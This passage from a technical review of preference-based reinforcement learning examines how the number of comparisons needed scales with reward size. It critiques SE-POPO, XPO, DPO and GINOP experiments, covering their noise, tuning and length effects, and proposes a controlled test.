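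Even crude ratings would help in the two-prompt example. If a single rating has a standard deviation of 10 units, as large as the gap, about 70 ratings are enough to distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 12 with a 5% error rate. The same task required at least 2,400 comparisons, even for a weaker guarantee.

Whitfill and Slocum collected ratings from five annotators on more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators reported taking 6–10% longer than for plain comparisons. In one experiment, they tested the trade-off between prompts directly by asking annotators which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. They then checked whether training on the answers to the individual prompts would favour the same model. DPO matched the annotators' overall preference in 83.3% of 401 cases, and the version with ratings matched it in 90.3%. In the 48 cases where the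 methods disagreed, the version with ratings matched it 91.7% of the time.

The gains in ordinary fine-tuning were smaller. On held-out data, the models trained with and without ratings gave the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting the examples by the amounts annotators said they would pay widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. On comparisons about style, DPO did better than training with ratings, 66.7% against 55.6%. This is consistent with training that trades improvements people value less for ones they value more. No annotator actually paid, though, so the stated amounts may differ from what people would pay.

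The paper also reports that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, and treats this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This evidence is weak because Bradley–Terry restricts the noise in judgements of one pair, not the spread of gaps across pairs. A more serious objection to using these ratings in the theorems above is that dollars and log-odds may measure different things.

A third option is to describe action A's gamble to annotators and let them judge it directly. If they valued it at its expected reward and otherwise followed Bradley–Terry, they would prefer the better action 73% of the time at any R, so a handful of comparisons would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring ratings from choices between lotteries as future work. Applying the same idea to whole models is less practical, because an annotator might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots is better overall.

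### Win rates instead of rewards

Another response is to change the objective from reward to win rate. A win rate always lies between 0 and 1, so n comparisons measure it to within about 1/√n whatever the rewards are. A learner with this objective can ignore the reward scale.

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When preferences depend only on the final state, they run two copies of a learning algorithm against each other and reward each copy when its outcome wins. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, about S²AH³/ε² comparisons are enough to find a policy that no other beats with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. This bound does not depend on the reward scale, and it holds even when transitions are random.

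If transitions are deterministic and a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. If transitions are random, the two can differ. Suppose action A has a 60% chance of producing a trajectory with reward 20 and otherwise produces one with reward 0, while action B always produces one with reward 15. A beats B in 59.6% of comparisons, but its average reward is 12, compared with 15 for B. B would win more than half of the comparisons only if its reward exceeded about 18.4.

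In the original gamble at R = 20, the action with the higher reward wins 50.005% of the time. This is a tie under any realistic tolerance, so the learner may choose either action and could lose a full unit of reward. The learner no longer needs exponentially many samples because either action meets the objective in both worlds.

POPO's win-rate regret uses a fixed opponent, and the choice of opponent is arbitrary. In both worlds, that choice alone determines which action looks better. Against the worthless trajectory, A wins 75% of the time (counting a tie as half a win) and B almost always wins. Against the valuable trajectory, A wins 25% of the time and B almost never wins.

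Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give a condition under which the two objectives coincide. They score each pair of outcomes with a margin, which is positive if the first is preferred. If the margin is a difference of rewards, maximising it is the same as maximising expected reward. The margin of x over z must then equal the margin of x over y plus that of y over z.

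The margin of a comparison, meaning its win probability minus one half, is approximately additive when reward gaps are small but far from additive when they are large. Two gaps of 5 each have a margin of 0.493, so additivity would give the combined gap of 10 a margin of about 0.987, but its actual margin is 0.49995. A win-rate objective is therefore a good substitute for reward at small reward scales, where the exponential dependence on reward scale was never a serious problem.

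A developer may still prefer win rates because they need no reward function and so remain meaningful when preferences are cyclic. Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that pairwise objectives don't have to be harder to optimise in long problems. If the objective averages single-step margins over an endless interaction, and the transitions meet a standard condition, then some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and a linear program finds it in polynomial time. The program takes the margins as given, so this result covers computing time but not the number of comparisons needed.

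### Rewards without any bound

Without a limit on R, no fixed number of comparisons is enough for the gamble, because a larger R can always make upsets too rare to appear. The rule of waiting for three upsets does not use R, and it is right about 96% of the time for any finite R above 10. But the learner cannot know in advance how many comparisons to plan for, because the expected wait grows with R, from 43,000 comparisons at R = 20 to about 940 million at R = 40.

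The Knockout tournament can find the best of a finite list with a comparison budget that doesn't depend on the reward scale. The same is true of finding an approximate von Neumann winner. With response times, the number of comparisons needed grows with the reward gap, so a fixed budget still requires a limit on the gap, though a much looser one than choices require. Ratings in money keep gaps bounded if annotators have to divide a fixed sum among all prompts, as in the scheme Whitfill and Slocum illustrate.

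A developer could also cap rewards relative to a fixed response, for instance by treating every gap above 5 as 5. Estimating the capped values then takes a manageable number of comparisons. But the fixed response has the same role as the opponent in a win rate. If it is poor, every good response reaches the cap and the objective cannot rank them.

If preferences are deterministic, the lower-reward response never wins a comparison. A learner that has seen a billion comparisons without such an upset cannot tell whether preferences are deterministic or R is 60, because at R = 60 the first upset is expected only after more than a trillion comparisons.

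## Experiments with language models and simulated bandits

The main experiments on these algorithms compare several methods in one setting at a time. They can show which method learned more from a given number of comparisons, but not how the number needed grows with R_max, which is what the theorems describe.

### XPO's proof of concept

In their May 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues tested XPO against versions of DPO that explore passively or by heuristics, and XPO matched them with significantly less preference data. Xie and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and note that exploration bonuses also helped VPO and SELM in separate tests of those methods. Chen and colleagues later reused the set-up, with three training iterations and a bonus that shrinks each iteration, and ran XPO as a baseline.

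### SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter model

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions. In each iteration, the current model wrote two responses to every prompt in a new portion of the data, a reward model picked the better one, and the model trained on the results. The three methods differed only in the loss. DPO had no bonus, XPO used its own, and SE-POPO used the version of the win-rate bonus that needs less computation.

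After the third iteration the results were as follows.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.37% | −2.33 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01% | −2.09 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | −2.03 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

The reward model that supplied the training labels also judged responses to the held-out prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are public chat benchmarks that use a different judge, a large language model. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The last column gives characters per answer on AlpacaEval.

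SE-POPO is ahead in every column, but its lead on held-out prompts is small, at 0.96 points. DPO gained 5.78 points between its second and third iterations, so SE-POPO's lead is equivalent to about a sixth of an iteration, or 6% of all the comparisons. By the same conversion, XPO's lead over DPO is equivalent to about a ninth of an iteration.

SE-POPO's lead is larger on AlpacaEval, where it beats DPO by 4.02 points. Chen and colleagues put little weight on public benchmarks, because in real use the people who judge a model would be the same kind of people who trained it. By that standard, the held-out column matters most, and SE-POPO has only a slight advantage there. They claim a large margin on all benchmarks in their introduction, but the table better supports the statement in their conclusion that SE-POPO can "match and sometimes outperform existing baselines".

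The three methods score nearly the same on nine academic benchmarks. SE-POPO leads on four, XPO on three and DPO on two in the printed third-iteration scores, although the paper's text reports three for DPO and two for XPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers, SE-POPO scores 77.63, DPO 77.55 and XPO 78.24. Training used general chat prompts, so these scores measure whether the models lost ability, not how well the methods explore on mathematics.

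### Noise and tuning

The results table gives one number for each method, without error bars or repeated training runs. SE-POPO's win rate is 0.32 points higher than XPO's and 0.96 points higher than DPO's. If the models' outcomes were independent, these differences would reach two standard errors only with about 150,000 and 17,000 test prompts, respectively. Testing the models on the same prompts lowers these figures somewhat, but it doesn't reduce variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the differences.

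AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If each is treated as a win or a loss, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.4 points. SE-POPO's lead over XPO is then less than one standard error, and its lead over DPO is about 1.7 standard errors. The actual standard errors are probably smaller, because the score averages graded judgements instead of counting wins.

Tuning favoured the two methods with a bonus. Chen and colleagues tried five values of the bonus weight and chose among them by performance on AlpacaEval, the benchmark where the advantage of these methods looks largest. DPO has no such weight to tune. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five would look 1.7 points better than it is, on average.

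The chosen weights over the three iterations were 0.001, 0.0005 and 0 for XPO, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for SE-POPO. All three methods therefore trained with the same loss in the third iteration, so any difference in the table comes from the first two iterations. XPO's nonzero weights are also far above the weight in its theorem, which is about 10⁻¹¹ before constants when R_max = V_max = 10 and β = 0.1, the value used in these runs. XPO's guarantee therefore does not cover the bonus tested here at that reward scale.

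### Longer answers

Reward models and language-model judges often favour longer answers, so a method can win more comparisons by producing longer answers that are no better. All three methods roughly doubled the base model's average answer length of 1,182 characters. SE-POPO's answers were longer than DPO's by 152 characters after the first iteration, 257 after the second and 101 after the third. The difference shrank once the bonus was switched off, which suggests that the bonus was at least partly responsible.

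Chen and colleagues expected this. The tested loss keeps only one of the two log-ratios in the analysed bonus. The remaining term rewards the model for lowering the probability of answers it has already given, which they say encourages longer answers. They speculate that the full bonus would counteract this because the missing term favours shorter answers, but none of the reported results use the full bonus.

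AlpacaEval partly corrects for answer length, and SE-POPO keeps its lead there. The held-out win rates have no such correction. Between DPO's second and third iterations, its answers grew by 212 characters and its win rate rose by 5.78 points. If a third of that rise came from length, another 101 characters would add about 0.9 points, nearly all of SE-POPO's lead in these win rates. The true share could be much smaller, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine it.

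### Testing the comparison policy

The polynomial guarantee depends mainly on improving the comparison policy, which every method did in these runs. DPO and XPO also drew both responses from the current model, although XPO's theorem assumes the second comes from the reference policy. The main results therefore compare three bonuses under the same sampling rule, and Li and Yan's lower bound does not apply to them because it assumes a fixed opponent.

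In a separate ablation, Chen and colleagues varied the opponent by training with iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current model and once with the second response always from the initial model. After the second iteration, the win rates were almost equal, at 86.95% with the current model as opponent and 86.83% with the initial model, while the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After the third iteration, the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%.

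The average rewards for that third iteration seem to be swapped in the February 2025 version of the paper. The printed values are −2.63 for the improving opponent and −0.02 for the fixed one, but according to the text, the fixed opponent left the reward distribution almost unchanged. In the main results, ordinary iterative DPO also has an average reward of −0.02 on the same kind of prompts. If the two values are swapped back, the improving opponent leads by about 2.6 units of reward but only 1.8 points of win rate.

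On that reading, the ablation is the paper's best experimental evidence for its theory, since the fixed opponent hardly lowered the win rate but left the average reward much lower. But the result could also arise because half of the responses in the training data come from an outdated model when the opponent is fixed, so the current model gets less feedback on its own mistakes. That would slow learning at any reward scale. The ablation has one run per condition, and its three iterations are too few to distinguish a long delay from somewhat slower progress.

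### GINOP in simulation

Simulated bandits take little enough compute to repeat, and their true rewards are known. Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP, their algorithm for choosing both responses together, in three settings with 30 possible responses each. Every run lasted 2,000 rounds, and they averaged the regret over 20 trials. The table adds the largest reward gap and κ, calculated from the reward formulas.

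| Reward function | Baselines | Largest gap | κ | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in 10, 15 or 20 features | MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB | At most 4 | At most 57 | GINOP |
| Ackley function, learned with a Matérn kernel | POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF | 12.5 | 260,000 | GINOP and MR-LPF, about equal |
| Cosine of a linear function | NDB-UCB, NDB-TS (neural networks) | At most 2 | At most 9.5 | GINOP |

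The Ackley function is a standard test for optimisers, with many local peaks and valleys. It varies by about 12.5 over the 30 points in the simulation, so if the rewards enter the Bradley–Terry model unscaled, this is a test at a large reward scale. Both GINOP and MR-LPF, the phased method of Kayal and colleagues, did well on it, and the bounds for both avoid κ in their main terms. Because κ is 260,000 here, GINOP's result is also the clearest sign in the simulations that the start-up term in its bound is too large.

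Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute the other methods' higher regret to their dependence on κ. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the methods also differ in other ways. For instance, CoLSTIM's recommended settings include an initial exploration phase that takes up 300 of the 2,000 rounds with 10 features and 600 with 20. In the cosine setting, κ is below 10, so a difference in regret there is more likely to come from something else, such as how the neural networks estimate uncertainty.

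The linear simulations come closest to a controlled series, but they vary the number of features and fix the bound on rewards at S = 2, so plotting results against the number of features shows little about the effect of reward scale. Adding features also makes the actual rewards more alike. If the parameter vector has the maximum length of 2, the gap between the best and worst of 30 random responses is typically about 2.6 with 10 features and 1.8 with 20, so κ falls from about 15 to about 8.

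### Reward scales in practice

Whether the exponential matters depends on how large reward gaps get. The SE-POPO results allow a rough estimate for one reward model, though Chen and colleagues do not make one. The estimate assumes that the reward gap between a model's response and its opponent's is normally distributed across prompts, that its spread stays about the same during training, and that the opponent does not change. DPO's win rate was 62.40% after one iteration and 72.37% after three, which correspond to average gaps of 0.32 and 0.59 standard deviations. Its average reward rose by 2.17 units between those iterations, so one standard deviation is about 7.8 units. The same calculation gives 7.9 for XPO and 7.6 for SE-POPO, and between 10 and 11 on AlpacaEval prompts.

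Given a standard deviation of 7.8, about 28% of DPO's final comparisons have a gap above 10. R_max for this reward model is therefore well above 10 if its scores are calibrated log-odds. They may not be, because a reward model can output a gap of 10 without anyone checking that people disagree as rarely as that gap implies.

Agreement between human annotators is a better guide for people's preferences. If two annotators each independently prefer the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

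| Agreement on a pair | Each prefers the better response | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.4% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 5.3 |
| 99.99% | 99.995% | 9.9 |

R_max depends on the most lopsided pairs, which an average over many pairs can hide. Overall agreement can be 75% even if annotators always agree on a few pairs. Still, label noise caps the reward gaps in the data at about 4.6 if annotators make a mistake in one of every hundred comparisons. At that scale, e^(R_max) is about 100, which is a large but manageable factor in the number of samples, and R_max⁷ is about 44,000.

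Large reward scales are more plausible when a machine supplies the labels. But reward models and programs that check answers score each response, so a learner with access to those scores doesn't need to infer them from comparisons. The theory matters most for judges that are very consistent but report only which response is better, such as a panel of experts or a language model asked to choose.

A large reward gap between right and wrong answers isn't enough to cause the exponential. Questions with objectively correct answers, the example in *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, have such a gap. If every correct answer is worth R and every wrong one 0, a policy that is right a fraction q of the time loses (1 − q) · R in reward. Against an opponent that is always wrong, its win rate is about (1 − q)/2 below the best possible. The reward loss is only about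 2R times the win-rate loss, so a weak opponent is good enough. The learner may still wait a long time for its first correct answer, which is a coverage problem.

The exponential dependence arises only when the good answers also differ in reward, as in the example with rewards 0, 9 and 10. Two correct proofs may both beat a wrong one almost every time, even though readers find one of them clearer. Mathematics therefore presents this difficulty when the quality of the explanation counts, but not when a checker only passes or fails each answer.

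### A direct test

Neither the SE-POPO runs nor the GINOP simulations vary the reward scale while holding everything else fixed. Multiplying every reward by a constant would not isolate the effect of scale, because it also widens the gap between the best and second-best responses, making them easier to tell apart.

A bandit simulation can avoid this by using 21 responses at every R, giving some of them rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to R, and the rest 0. The top two rewards are then always one unit apart. The reference policy should almost always give a response worth 0, with the same small probability of a good one at every R, so that lucky draws do not end the test early. The experimenter would run the same learner against a fixed opponent and against an improving one, and count the comparisons it needs to bring its average reward within, say, a quarter of a unit of the best.

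The experiments need a wide range of R to distinguish e^R growth from R⁷ growth. Between R = 4 and R = 12, e^R grows about 3,000-fold and R⁷ about 2,200-fold, so the two would be hard to tell apart by total growth. Between R = 4 and R = 20, e^R grows by a factor of 8.9 million and R⁷ by a factor of 78,000. If the improving opponent works as well as the earlier example with 11 responses suggests, the number of samples it needs should grow far more slowly than either, and even a modest range of R would distinguish it from the fixed opponent.

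In experiments with a language model, an existing reward model can stand in for the true reward. For each prompt, the experimenter sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of the base model's response scores, leaves scores above it unchanged, and multiplies the distance below it by a factor c. Raising c moves poor responses further from good ones without changing the differences among the good ones. At a fixed β, the best policy also keeps the same relative odds among responses above the threshold. This reward model's scores already seem to vary so widely that c would need to be below 1 to reach the scales at which people probably operate.

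The labels must be random draws with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the judge always picks the higher score, changing c doesn't change any labels, so the experiment cannot detect an effect of c. Each condition also needs several training runs. Every method needs the same tuning budget, must be tuned on prompts kept out of the final test, and must be compared with the others at matched answer lengths.

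If the flat part of the sigmoid causes the ablation result, the advantage of an improving opponent should grow quickly as c rises, measured in comparisons needed to reach a given score on the original scale. If the advantage is about the same at every c, the outdated responses in the training data are the more likely cause.
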